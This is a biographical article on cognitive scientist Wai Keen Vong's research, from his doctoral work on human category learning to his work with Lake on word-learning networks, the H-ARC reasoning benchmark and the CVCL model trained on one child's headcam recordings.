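# Wai Keen Vong: from human category learning to a model trained on a child's headcam

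## Doctoral research at Adelaide: how people learn categories (to 2018)

Wai Keen Vong is a computational cognitive scientist, who studies the mind by building computer models of the problems it solves and comparing them with what people do. Vong completed a PhD at the University of Adelaide in 2018, worked at Rutgers University–Newark and then with Brenden Lake at New York University, and later moved to industry. Vong is best known for a 2024 paper in *Science* about a neural network trained to link words to images using 61 hours of video from one child's head-mounted camera.

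According to the NYU Center for Data Science's profile, Wai Keen Vong studies how people learn language and concepts from naturalistic experience. Vong's doctoral research approached that question less directly, by having adults sort made-up objects on a screen.

Learning a category is logically harder than it looks. Suppose a child hears "dog" as a spotted dog runs past. The word might mean that one animal, all dogs, all pets, or everything with spots. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out in 1960 that the evidence never settles what a word refers to, because infinitely many meanings fit it. Further examples rule out some meanings but still leave infinitely many others. A child who decides that spots identify dogs will name spotted dogs correctly but will also call a Bengal cat a dog.

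Children learn words anyway, so they must favour some generalisations over others. Cognitive scientists call such a preference an inductive bias, whether it is built in or learned. For instance, people tend to assume that an object has only one name, and they rely on shape to decide what else a name applies to. Researchers still debate which biases learners have.

Vong's doctoral thesis, *From simple to complex categories* (2018), looked at two kinds of information that could narrow the choice. One is the label, the category name a learner gets along with an object. The other is category structure, the way an object's features relate to its category. Roger Shepard and colleagues showed in 1961 that structure matters. They took eight objects, each with three two-valued features, and split them into two groups in six different ways. People learned some of the splits faster than others, which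 would not happen if they were simply memorising the objects one by one. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis argued that everyday categories seldom follow a neat rule and instead have a family resemblance structure, in which many features each predict membership imperfectly.

The thesis, dated January 2018, consists of three studies. Vong asked what people do when only some objects have labels, whether they can learn systems in which one object belongs to several categories, and how they cope with objects that have many features. Andrew Perfors, Danielle Navarro and Andrew Hendrickson supervised the work. Anna Ma-Wyatt took over as supervisor at the very end, and the university's catalogue lists only Ma-Wyatt as advisor. Vong designed and ran the experiments in all three studies and, according to the signed authorship statements, did 75 to 80 per cent of the work.

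### When a few labels help

In a typical laboratory experiment on categories, participants learn the right name for every object. Outside the laboratory, such labels are rarer. Vong's example is a walk through an art gallery with a friend who names the painter of only a few pictures. Researchers call learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones semi-supervised learning. Earlier studies had mostly tested whether the unlabelled examples add anything to what people learn from the labelled ones, and their results conflicted.

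Vong, Navarro and Perfors (2016), in *The helpfulness of category labels in semi-supervised learning depends on category structure*, asked what a few labels add to a child's abundant unlabelled experience. Labels could help a great deal, since even ten objects can be grouped in more than 100,000 ways, but they could also add nothing when the categories are easy to tell apart. Nobody needs a label to see that Picasso and Monet were different painters, though a novice might well need one for Klee and Kandinsky.

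In the experiment, which also forms a chapter of the thesis, 504 participants sorted 16 rectangles into as many groups as they liked. The rectangles varied in height and in the length of a grey bar inside them. For some participants, the rectangles formed three well-separated clusters, and for others the clusters were barely separated. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw three labelled rectangles, either one from each cluster or a set that left one cluster unlabelled.

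With well-separated clusters, people mostly found the three groups whatever labels they saw, even when one group had none. Unhelpful labels made participants agree with each other somewhat less but did not change the overall strategy. When the clusters were blurred and unlabelled, participants divided evenly between sorting the objects into three groups, two groups by height, and two groups by bar length. One label per cluster pushed them towards three groups. With the less helpful labels, which were inconsistent with sorting by height, people mostly split between the other two solutions. So labels guide learners mainly when the objects alone leave the grouping unclear.

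Vong and the supervisors tested whether an existing theory, John Anderson's Rational Model of Categorization, could explain these results. The model forms groups as objects arrive. Before it takes features into account, the *i*-th object has probability *M*/(*i* − 1 + α) of joining an existing group with *M* members, so larger groups are more likely to gain it. The probability that it starts a new group is α/(*i* − 1 + α), where the constant α sets how readily new groups form. The model then adjusts these probabilities using features and labels. The original version required the number of labels in advance, so Vong let new labels appear by the same mechanism as new groups. The proportion of people choosing each solution correlated at 0.92 with the proportion of model runs choosing it. The model matched people least well when the clusters were blurred and the labels unhelpful, because it kept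 sorting by height after people had mostly stopped.

Bröker, Love and Dayan (2022) continued work on the original question in *When unsupervised training benefits category learning*. They found that unlabelled trials can help or harm learning, and that they help when they agree with what the learner already knows about the category structure. This fits the Adelaide result rather well, in that the value of labelled and unlabelled examples depends on how they line up with each other.

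### Categories that overlap

The second study of the thesis, still unpublished in 2018, tested whether labels alone are enough to teach people systems of categories in which an object has more than one name. A dog, for example, is also an animal and often a pet. All dogs are animals, so "dog" and "animal" form a taxonomy, while "pet" cuts across species and includes some birds and some mammals.

In the first experiment, 148 participants learned two names for each of eight bug-like creatures. Everyone saw the same creatures, but some participants learned names that formed a taxonomy, while others learned names that cut across each other. Average accuracy rose from 71% on the first test without feedback to 76% on the second. Neither system was noticeably harder to learn, although the statistical evidence for no difference was weak. When participants were then asked which of two new creatures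 belonged with a third, they chose according to the system they had learned, even for creatures with features they had never seen.

Vong saw a problem with this, because participants might have learned only which body parts to look at, without grasping how the categories fitted together. In a second experiment, 397 people learned two sets of objects in succession, with category systems that either matched or differed. If people had learned the system itself, they should have learned the second set faster when its system matched the first. The 229 people who mastered both sets took an average of 3.63 blocks of training for the first and 2.57 for the second, but the improvement was no greater when the systems matched.

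Participants had apparently carried over something simpler. They no longer assumed that each object had only one name, which would help with either system. Most people ticked one name for the object on the first trial of the first set, but on the first trial of the second set, before any feedback, the most common choice was two. Vong never asked participants to reconstruct the system they had learned, so they may have known the names but not the relations between them.

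### The curse of dimensionality

The study that drew the most notice dealt with the large number of features in the world. If objects have *N* features with two possible values each, there are $2^N$ possible objects and $2^{2^N}$ ways of splitting them into two categories. Four features make 16 objects and 65,536 splits. Sixteen features make 65,536 objects, and the number of splits has nearly 20,000 digits. A learner who sees a hundred examples has then seen less than 0.2% of the possible objects. This rapid growth in objects and categories, which makes it harder to learn from limited data, is called the curse of dimensionality. The problem was familiar in statistics and machine learning, but far fewer people had asked how it affects human learners, mainly because psychologists usually gave their participants objects with only a few features.

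In the few experiments that did vary the number of features, extra features hurt learning in some, helped in others and made no difference in a few. Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2016), in *Do additional features help or harm during category learning?*, suspected that the results differed because the experiments had used different category structures. If only one feature is informative, adding others makes it harder to find, but if every feature is informative, whichever one a learner picks is likely to help.

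That conference paper, a study with 442 participants, won Vong the Marr Prize for the best student paper. The Cognitive Science Society's *Conference awards* page lists Vong as the 2016 winner. The prize honours David Marr, and Vong's thesis adopted his "computational level" of explanation, which starts from the problem a mind has to solve.

The full version, *Do Additional Features Help or Hurt Category Learning?*, appeared in *Cognitive Science* in March 2019. For the first experiment, Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues recruited 886 people online to label cartoon amoebas as either a "bivimia" or a "lorifen". The features were the amoeba's legs. Each amoeba had 4, 10 or 16 legs, and each leg came in one of two forms. Each participant did 100 trials and was told the right answer after every one.

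In every condition, one randomly chosen leg was 90% predictive, meaning that anyone who used that leg alone would be right nine times in ten. Depending on the condition, the other legs were all 50% predictive (no better than a coin toss), all 70% predictive, or all 90% predictive. When every leg was 90% predictive, the categories had a family resemblance structure. The three numbers of legs and three structures combined to give nine conditions, and each person took part in only one.

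| Predictiveness of the other features | Accuracy lost, 4 to 10 features | Accuracy lost, 10 to 16 features | Accuracy lost, 4 to 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (one feature matters) | 11 points | 3 points | 15 points |
| 70% (intermediate) | 8 points | 4 points | 11 points |
| 90% (all matter equally) | 1 point | 3-point gain | 2-point gain |

These are statistical estimates, so the steps need not add up exactly. The 95% interval is 7 to 22 points for the 15-point loss and 5 to 17 points for the 11-point loss. Most of the loss had appeared by 10 features, and the further losses up to 16 features are small enough to be due to chance. Where all the features mattered, the differences are indistinguishable from zero.

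In that condition, people who saw sixteen legs did no better than people who saw four. This is surprising because each extra leg was a new, independent clue, and someone who combined sixteen clues, each right nine times in ten, would almost never make a mistake. The extra legs may not have helped because the task was already so easy that accuracy had little room to improve.

A second experiment, with 888 people, tested that explanation. All the categories now had a family resemblance structure, and all the legs in a given condition were equally predictive, at 90%, 80% or 70%. Accuracy fell by about 11 points at each step down. The number of legs still made no difference, even in the 70% condition, where people ended at only 63% correct and extra clues had plenty of room to help.

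The same pattern explains most of the older disagreements. In the studies where extra features hurt learning, those features were irrelevant. Most of the studies that found no effect used family resemblance categories. Two older experiments found a benefit, but in both, something else about the categories changed along with the number of features.

The program drew each amoeba at random from its category, which produced many typical, easy specimens when all the legs were 90% predictive. Because this could have raised accuracy, Vong and colleagues also compared amoebas that were equally likely to appear. Accuracy was still higher when all the legs mattered than when only one did.

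### Three models of the learner

To explain the results, Vong and colleagues ran three models through the same 100-trial experiment, 10,000 times per condition. The models differ in how much information about each amoeba they use.

The "optimal" model uses everything. For each category *y* it works out

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y)\prod_i p(x_i \mid y)$$

Here $x$ is the amoeba and $x_i$ is the form of its $i$-th leg. For each category, the model multiplies how common the category is by how often each of the amoeba's leg forms has appeared in it, then chooses the category with the higher score. This is correct only if the features vary independently within a category. The experimenters made sure that they did, so the model performs as well as anyone could.

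The "rule" model uses one guess at a time, such as "if the third leg is forked, answer bivimia". It keeps the guess after a right answer and draws a replacement after a wrong one, with better odds for guesses that have done well before. A guess's score is (1 + correct answers) / (2 + trials used), so an untried guess starts at one half.

The "limited" model falls between the optimal model and the rule model. Like the optimal model, it keeps a running estimate of how strongly each feature goes with each category. But on any trial it attends to a single feature, chooses a category using that feature alone, and updates only that feature's estimates. It switches between features in much the same way the rule model switches between guesses.

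The optimal model performed far too well to match people. It beat them in every condition, and it improved with extra informative features while people did not. Both one-feature models reproduced the human pattern. This is because a learner who looks at one feature at a time will often look at a useless one when only one of sixteen matters. When all sixteen are equally informative, it doesn't matter which one the learner looks at, and having more of them doesn't help because the learner never combines them.

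Choosing between the two one-feature models is harder. In an appendix to the thesis, Vong reports average errors of 0.038 for the limited model and 0.029 for the rule model in the first experiment, and 0.028 and 0.037 in the second, so neither did better overall. The optimal model's errors were much larger, at 0.228 and 0.217. In the 2016 conference paper, an early form of the limited model had the lower error, 0.026 against the rule model's 0.033, but that advantage disappeared with a larger sample and small changes to the formulas.

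Because a group average may not resemble anyone in the group, Vong and colleagues also matched each participant to the model whose predictions came closest to that person's accuracy. In most conditions, the limited model was the best match for the most participants. In the hardest conditions, many people were best matched by a model that guessed at random, which suggests that they had learned nothing.

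There is therefore strong evidence against a learner who pools all the features, but much weaker evidence for the limited model over the rule model. Even the limited model is probably too restrictive, since Vong notes in the thesis that people in other experiments do seem to combine more than one feature. It is also unclear why people would use so few. Their memory may be limited, or they may have adapted to a world in which features tend to go together, so that a second and third feature often repeat what the first one shows and relying on a few good ones is sensible.

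In all three studies, the experimenter had also made learning easier by deciding in advance what the features were. In the amoeba stimuli, for example, legs were a feature with two possible forms. A child has to work out what counts as a feature while learning the categories. In the closing chapter, Vong suggested approaching this problem with deep learning, since deep networks find their own features in raw images. Cognitive scientists had mostly used networks that others had already trained on existing image collections, and Vong pointed out that this left open how people and networks might learn the same features from scratch. Vong later took up that problem with the headcam model, using a child's own recordings. Before that, Vong took a post at Rutgers University–Newark, having visited Patrick Shafto's laboratory there as a student.

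## Rutgers and NYU: models of teaching, words and abstract reasoning (2018–2024)

Vong listed the Department of Mathematics and Computer Science at Rutgers University–Newark as an address on papers from May 2017, before finishing the thesis, to March 2019, when Vong and colleagues published the full study of the curse of dimensionality. The papers don't give a job title. Patrick Shafto, an associate professor there, led the CoDaS laboratory and, in a profile for The Conversation, described its goal as bridging cognitive science and data science. By March 2020 Vong had moved to New York University, whose Center for Data Science lists Vong as a research scientist in its Human and Machine Learning lab.

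### Learning from a helpful teacher

In the Adelaide amoeba experiments, a program drew the examples at random, whereas parents and teachers pick examples they expect to help. A learner who knows this can infer something from the choice. Shafto and others had been developing mathematical models of this idea since 2008.

Suppose a teacher wants to convey a concept *h* by showing a set of examples *D*. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, wrote the problem as two equations, one for the teacher and one for the learner:

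$$P_T(D \mid h) = \frac{P_L(h \mid D)\,P_{T_0}(D)}{P_T(h)} \qquad\qquad P_L(h \mid D) = \frac{P_T(D \mid h)\,P_{L_0}(h)}{P_L(D)}$$

The left-hand equation gives the probability that the teacher picks *D* to convey *h*, which is high when *D* would lead the learner to *h*. The right-hand equation gives the probability that the learner infers *h* from *D*, which is high when a teacher with *h* in mind would have picked *D*. The terms with a zero represent what the teacher and learner favoured beforehand, and the denominators make the probabilities add up to one. Each equation depends on the other, so they are solved by starting with a guess and alternating between them until the numbers stop changing.

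For example, a teacher might have a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, and show one of them to convey either "dog" or "animal". If the learner thinks the picture was chosen at random from those that fit the word, seeing the dog makes "dog" two-thirds likely, because a teacher conveying "animal" would have shown the cat half the time. A teacher who allows for this shows the cat three times in four when the word is "animal". A learner who expects this gives "dog" a probability of four-fifths after seeing the dog. Another round of this reasoning raises the probability to six-sevenths, and it approaches certainty with further rounds.

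Yang and colleagues, with Vong fifth of six authors, also proposed a measure of how well such teaching works, the Transmission Index:

$$\mathrm{TI} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h}\sum_{D} P_L(h \mid D)\,P_T(D \mid h)$$

This is the probability that the learner ends up with the concept the teacher meant, averaged over all $|\mathcal{H}|$ concepts. In the dog-and-cat example, it is two-thirds when the teacher shows any fitting picture and the learner doesn't consider why the teacher chose it, and it approaches one as they adjust to each other. The 2018 conference paper includes a theorem about which inductive biases let a learner benefit fully from this kind of cooperation.

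In *A unifying computational framework for teaching and active learning* (2019), Yang, Vong and two colleagues applied the same reasoning to someone learning alone. Researchers usually model a learner who can choose what to look at next as seeking the option expected to be most informative. In their Self-Teaching model, the learner instead chooses examples as a teacher would, with itself as the pupil. The model reproduces much of the behaviour of the information-seeking account.

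### Teaching people what a machine has learned

Most tests of these ideas had used small, artificial concepts, because a teacher who compares every possible set of examples soon has too many to compare. Vong, Sojitra and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian teaching of image categories*, tried the method on photographs. Vong was first of five authors and contributed equally with Ravi Sojitra. They used only the teacher's half of the theory, which researchers call Bayesian teaching. If the teacher has no prior preference among sets, the equation reduces to

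$$P_T(D \mid \Theta^*) = \frac{p_L(\Theta^* \mid D)}{\sum_{D'} p_L(\Theta^* \mid D')}$$

Here $\Theta^*$ is what the teacher wants to convey, and the sum runs over all the sets $D'$ the teacher could have shown. The teacher therefore chooses a set with probability proportional to how strongly it would point a learner to $\Theta^*$.

Vong and colleagues wanted to convey what a statistical classifier had learned. They trained it on 484 photographs of children expressing six emotions. The classifier represents each emotion roughly as an average face with individual faces scattered around it, which makes it easy to calculate what a learner would infer from any three photographs. That matters because the 95 faces it classed as disgusted can form 138,415 sets of three.

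The 105 participants, recruited online, read that a robot had learned to sort faces into categories. On each trial they saw a face and two rows of three example faces, and predicted which row's category the robot would choose. They received no feedback, and the instructions did not mention emotions. One group saw the example sets that the formula ranked highest, another saw the lowest-ranked sets, and a third saw random ones.

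People predicted the classifier's answer 72.5% of the time with the best sets, 69.3% with random sets and 66.6% with the worst. Guessing would give 50%. The formula picked better examples, but the gain was small. Vong and colleagues suggested two reasons. They had chosen each category's examples without considering the other category's examples or the face to be classified, and some supposedly unhelpful sets worked well. People also already know a lot about facial expressions, so three photographs may do little to change their minds about what counts as the same expression.

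### Learning words from pictures

At NYU, Vong returned to the problem of how a child who hears "dog" works out what it means. If the child first hears the word while looking at a spotted dog, it could refer to the dog or to its spots, but the next time someone says "dog", the dog may have no spots. Cross-situational learning means working out what a word refers to by tracking what tends to be present when someone uses it. Linda Smith and Chen Yu had shown in the laboratory that both adults and infants can do this.

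Earlier computer models could do it too, but their designers gave them each object as a ready-made symbol. This leaves out how a child recognises a dog that looks different from the last one, and Vong had criticised much the same shortcut at the end of the thesis. Neural networks avoid this shortcut by turning each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, sentence or image. Similar-looking images tend to get similar embeddings, so a word learned for one can carry over to another.

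In *Learning word-referent mappings and concepts from raw inputs*, Vong and Lake (2020) started with scenes of two to four handwritten digits, each paired with a caption naming the digits. The network had to judge whether a scene and a caption belonged together. Vong and Lake made the mismatched pairs by swapping captions between scenes, and did not tell the network which word went with which digit. The network still learned these word-referent mappings. With enough data, it found the right digit for a word more than 90% of the time in every condition. It could also do this for digits in unfamiliar handwriting, but needed about ten times as many examples.

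After training on only 72 word-object pairs, the network got 93%, 72% and 58% right with two, three and four objects per scene, close to the 89%, 72% and 56% that adults had scored in a similar experiment. But the network had gone through its training examples 1,000 times, and it had to learn only ten words, while the adults had to learn eighteen.

*Cross-Situational Word Learning With Multimodal Neural Networks* (Vong and Lake, 2022) made the comparison fairer. In most of its simulations, the networks went through the trials only once and in order, as a participant would. Vong was the first of two authors on both papers.

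The 2022 networks used contrastive learning, which makes the embeddings of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. Each trial consists of several pictures of unusual objects and several made-up words. The network first scores how well the words and pictures fit:

$$s(v,u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_{j}\,(v_j \cdot u_i)$$

The $u_i$ are the embeddings of the *M* words and the $v_j$ are those of the pictures. The product $v_j \cdot u_i$ is larger the better the two lists of numbers agree, and each word counts only with its best-fitting picture. The network then recalls the pictures $v'$ and words $u'$ of a randomly chosen earlier trial, and adjusts its embeddings to reduce

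$$L = \max(0,\; s(v',u) - s(v,u) + 1) + \max(0,\; s(v,u') - s(v,u) + 1)$$

This falls to zero once the real combination of words and pictures scores at least one point higher than either swapped combination. A single trial doesn't show which word goes with which picture. But over many trials the correct links recur while the accidental ones change, so learning the correct links is the better way to reduce *L*.

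Vong and Lake called this the scene-caption network. They also built an object-word network, which treats every possible word-picture pair in a trial as a match. They compared both with seven phenomena from word-learning research, and the networks reproduced four. They used only a variant of the scene-caption network for the test on learning visual features (fourth row of the table).

| Phenomenon | What the networks did | Captured? |
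|---|---|---|
| More words and objects per trial make learning harder | Learned fewer words as ambiguity grew, at close to human levels | Yes |
| A learner can retain a word after very few clear examples | Retained it after one example, unless that example came at the very start | Yes |
| Words extend to new, similar-looking objects | Recognised objects in new colours and textures almost as well as the originals | Yes |
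| Learners can acquire visual features along with words | Reached nearly perfect accuracy on new handwritten digits, given enough examples | Yes |
| A new word probably names the object without a name | Showed no reliable preference for the new object | No |
| People give up that assumption when the evidence goes against it | Accepted several meanings, but without first favouring one | No |
| Seeing some words very often helps people learn others | Showed no such benefit | No |

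All three failures involve mutual exclusivity, the assumption that an object has only one name. When children see a cup and an unfamiliar gadget and are asked for the "toma", they pick the gadget, and some do so by 17 months of age. After one such trial, the scene-caption network chose the new object 75% of the time, but this preference appeared or disappeared when Vong and Lake changed the training settings. The object-word network had no preference.

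In the last test in the table, the missing bias matters during learning itself. Andrew Hendrickson and Andrew Perfors, two of Vong's former supervisors, had found that people learn about twice as many words of a given frequency when a few other words come up very often. They proposed that people learn the frequent words first and then rule out the objects those words name as meanings for other words. The scene-caption network matched people's accuracy when word frequencies were uneven, but it did just as well when they were even, so it was apparently not ruling anything out.

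The one-name assumption can't be absolute, because Vong's Adelaide participants dropped it when they found that each creature had two names. A good model would need to start with the assumption and give it up when the evidence requires. Vong and Lake suggested that building in such a bias might fix all three failures at once. They also noted that the networks adjust their links gradually, whereas some experiments suggest that people test one explicit guess at a time.

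For six of the seven tests, the network's image-processing part had already been trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. Vong and Lake treated this as a rough substitute for the visual experience that participants bring to an experiment. That is reasonable for adults, but it provides the network with much of what a small child still has to learn. For the remaining test, they started with an untrained network and handwritten digits. This showed that the network could learn visual features and words together, although digits are far simpler than the scenes a child sees at home. In 2020, they had already named recordings from children's head-mounted cameras as a possible next step.

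### Classic category tasks as raw images

Vong also returned to category learning to ask whether a network could supply the features that experimenters had previously specified by hand. Roger Shepard and colleagues' 1961 tasks, which ask people to split eight objects into two groups, were an obvious test. Psychologists call the six kinds of split Types I to VI. In Type I, a single feature determines an object's group. Type II depends on a combination of two features, such as large squares and small triangles against small squares and large triangles. Type VI has no simpler rule, so people have to memorise all eight objects. The classic result is that people learn Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III to V at about the same speed, and Type VI last.

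In *Modeling artificial category learning from pixels* (2021), Tartaglini, Vong and Lake attached image networks to ALCOVE, a well-known 1992 model that compares a new object with remembered examples and learns which features to attend to. They tried three image networks, all trained beforehand on photographs, and three sets of pictures that psychologists had used.

ALCOVE produced the human order in 57% of simulations with hand-coded features, but in only 19 of 486 with features from the image networks. All 19 used the same network and picture set. Versions that could not learn where to direct attention never produced the order. Results improved when Tartaglini and colleagues looked separately at each way of assigning the visible features to the task, instead of averaging over them. The full model then produced the human order in 19.6% of cases, compared with 15.4% without learned attention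 and 9.3% for a simpler network with no remembered examples.

Models that came close to the human pattern typically failed by learning Type II too slowly. One likely reason is that ALCOVE had to spread its attention over 512 to 4,096 features that did not correspond clearly to size, shape or colour. A 2013 study also found that people reliably learn Type II faster than Type IV only when they know to look for a rule, so the human benchmark is less secure than it seems. Still, the results with hand-coded features were different enough to show that these networks could not simply replace them.

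### Abstract reasoning

At NYU, Vong also collaborated on research into whether neural networks can grasp relations between objects. "Same" and "different" are basic examples because they apply to any two objects, whatever they look like. In *Deep neural networks can learn generalizable same-different visual relations* (2023), Alexa Tartaglini and six colleagues, including Vong as fourth author, reported that networks can learn this distinction in a form that generalises. Vong also co-wrote *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), on how vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, represent relations between objects.

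A larger project measured how well people do on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that researchers use to test AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An earlier estimate of human accuracy was 83.8%, but it came from only 40 of the 400 training puzzles, and researchers believed the 400 public evaluation puzzles were much harder.

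In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested 1,729 people, who between them covered all 800 ARC puzzles. Vong was second of four authors. Most participants got five puzzles, with three attempts at each, and about ten to twelve people tried each puzzle. Average accuracy was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles. Counting only first attempts, it was 59.9% and 47.8%, respectively.

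Many people dropped out, including about a quarter of those working on the evaluation set. LeGris and colleagues therefore recalculated the average scores as if the dropouts had failed every remaining puzzle, and again as if they had solved them all. This gave a range of 73.3% to 77.2% for the training set and 55.9% to 68.9% for the evaluation set. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one person found the solution.

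People then scored well above the AI systems in the comparison. With two attempts per evaluation puzzle, they averaged 60.2%, against 42% for a system that had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs. AI systems have since done well on the successor tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and, on the newer ARC-AGI-3, 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

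## The headcam model: learning words from one child's recordings (2023–2024)

By 2022, Vong and Lake had a network that could learn words from pictures, but the pictures came from laboratory experiments. Learning from the speech and scenes of an ordinary childhood would be a harder test. SAYCam, a collection of head-mounted camera recordings from three young children, called S, A and Y, made that test possible. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes how the collection was made. Andrew Perfors, one of Vong's supervisors at Adelaide, was among the paper's five authors.

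The children wore a small camera on a headband for about two hours a week, starting when they were six to eight months old. Their families aimed to record once a week at a fixed time and once at a random time, wherever the child was. Each session ran until the battery died or 90 minutes had passed. If a child refused to wear the camera, the parents put it down nearby. The collection grew to more than 500 hours of video. Researchers can apply to use it if their institution has an ethics board and they have completed ethics training.

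College students had transcribed only 16.5% of the collection by 2021, and S was the only child with a large share of the speech transcribed. The NYU group therefore used 61 hours of S's headcam video, recorded in Australia when S was 6 to 25 months old. They kept the parents' speech and left out S's. For each utterance, they took five frames per second from up to the first 6.4 seconds of video. This gave them about 37,500 utterances and 600,000 frames.

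The words match the frames only loosely. Parents mention food that is out of view, or a ball hidden by a cup. The timing is also approximate, because the group split long stretches of transcript into sentences and estimated when each one began.

### What the words alone can teach

Wentao Wang, Vong, Najoung Kim and Lake started with the transcripts in *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience* (2023). They built on work from 1990 by Jeffrey Elman, who had trained small networks to predict the next word in artificial sentences. Elman's networks learned to separate nouns from verbs without being given either category. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the same would happen with the speech one real child heard. Their training text had about 225,000 words and punctuation marks, which they estimated at 0.5% to 4% of what a child hears in the first two years.

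One of their networks, an LSTM, predicted each word in an utterance from the words before it. A simpler one, CBOW, predicted a missing word from its immediate neighbours. Both networks learned clearly different embeddings for nouns and verbs, and separated verbs that take an object from verbs that don't. The LSTM's noun embeddings also formed groups such as animals, clothing and body parts. "Milk", "farm" and "cow" were close together too, because a parent had read S a picture book about a farm.

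To check that the networks used this knowledge, Wang and colleagues blanked out 2,412 nouns and verbs in utterances that were not used in training. The LSTM correctly predicted whether the missing word was a noun or a verb in 98% of cases, and CBOW did so in 91%. Always answering "verb" would have been correct in 65%.

The LSTM did less well on grammar. Given pairs like "I saw this toy" and "I saw this toys", it picked the correct version 67.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When a verb had to agree with its subject, it was right only 55.7% of the time. Children also learn subject-verb agreement fairly late, between about two and nearly four years of age, and the transcripts stop at 25 months.

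A third network received a video frame along with each utterance. It predicted words slightly better, with the largest gains for nouns and verbs, but its word embeddings kept much the same structure. Most of what these networks learned about language therefore came from which words occur together. A network trained only on the transcripts can learn to group "cow" with other animals, but it can't identify a cow in a video frame.

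### The question in *Science*

Vong, Wang and colleagues published *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* in *Science* on 2 February 2024. They asked whether a learner can acquire word-referent mappings from one child's input without strong inductive biases.

Babies begin connecting words to things at six to nine months, and by 18 to 24 months they understand about 300 words on average. One theory is that they start by simple association, as in cross-situational learning. Other researchers have argued that association is too weak because, as Quine pointed out, any word has endless possible meanings. In their view, children also need innate knowledge, assumptions such as one name per object, or an ability to work out what a speaker has in mind.

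Experiments support each of these accounts, often with children of different ages, so they don't show which abilities a beginner could do without. Vong and colleagues built a model that could do little more than learn associations, and trained it on what S saw and heard. If it learned words, a beginner would not need all of the extra abilities.

Vong wrote the paper with Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Lake. Orhan and Lake had trained vision networks on SAYCam in 2020. According to the paper's contribution statement, all four helped conceive the project, build the models and edit the text. Vong and Lake carried out the investigation, Vong, Wang and Lake made the figures, and Vong wrote the first draft.

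### How CVCL works

The model, CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), has one network for images and another for language. It learns to produce similar embeddings for a video frame and the words spoken at that moment.

Vong and colleagues trained the vision network first. Unlike the one in most of the 2022 simulations, it learned only from S's video, without labels. The researchers then froze all of it except a final layer, which converts its output into an embedding that can be compared with those for language.

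The language network gives each word its own embedding and averages these to get the embedding of an utterance, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same embedding. The model has no grammar, and it gets no information about which word in an utterance names something visible.

Training uses contrastive learning, as in the 2022 model. The program takes a batch of utterances, each with one of its frames, and treats these as the matching pairs. Every other combination of frame and utterance in the batch counts as a mismatch. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, wrote out the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, when they extended the work to all three children:

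$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

$$L_{\text{utterance}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{frame}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{utterance}}$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs in the batch, $v_i$ is the embedding of the *i*-th frame and $u_i$ is the embedding of its utterance. The product $v_i \cdot u_j$ measures how similar a frame and an utterance are. The fraction in the first line is the probability the model gives to the right utterance for a frame, out of all the utterances in the batch. The fraction in the second line is the probability it gives to the right frame for an utterance, out of all the frames. The temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

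As an illustration with made-up numbers, take a batch of two pairs. One is a frame of a bucket with "there's the bucket", and the other is a frame of a cat with "look at the cat". Suppose that each frame has a similarity of 0.8 with its own utterance and 0.2 with the other one, and that τ is 0.5. The probability of the right match is then

$$\frac{e^{0.8/0.5}}{e^{0.8/0.5}+e^{0.2/0.5}} = \frac{4.95}{4.95+1.49} \approx 0.77$$

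The loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, in both directions, so the average is also 0.26. A model that could not distinguish the utterances would give each a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the embeddings to lower the loss further. A lower temperature turns the same difference in similarity into a larger difference in probability. At 0.07, the value Vong and Lake used in their later models, these similarities would give the right match a probability above 0.999.

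Cross-situational learning then works much as it did in the 2022 networks, because the correct links recur from pair to pair while accidental ones change. A word like "the" appears everywhere, so it does little to distinguish one frame from another. The model adjusts all its words a little at a time, without having to list possible meanings and eliminate them.

### Testing it like a child

Researchers often test a young child's vocabulary by saying a word and seeing which picture the child looks at. Vong and colleagues tested CVCL in a similar way, giving it one word and four images. The model's answer was the image whose embedding was most similar to the word's. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

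The first test used frames from S's own videos and 22 concepts that S had seen and heard about, including "ball", "crib", "stairs" and "kitchen". The second used 64 concepts, each shown as a single object on a white background, similar to the pictures in infant experiments. Vong and colleagues compared CVCL with two deliberately damaged versions and two models with better training data.

| Model | 22 concepts from S's video | 64 isolated objects |
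|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL with shuffled pairs | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with random visual features | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled images | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version trained on the same frames and utterances, but paired at random. It performed at chance, so CVCL's success depends on pairing utterances with frames from the same moment, when the words' referents tend to be visible.

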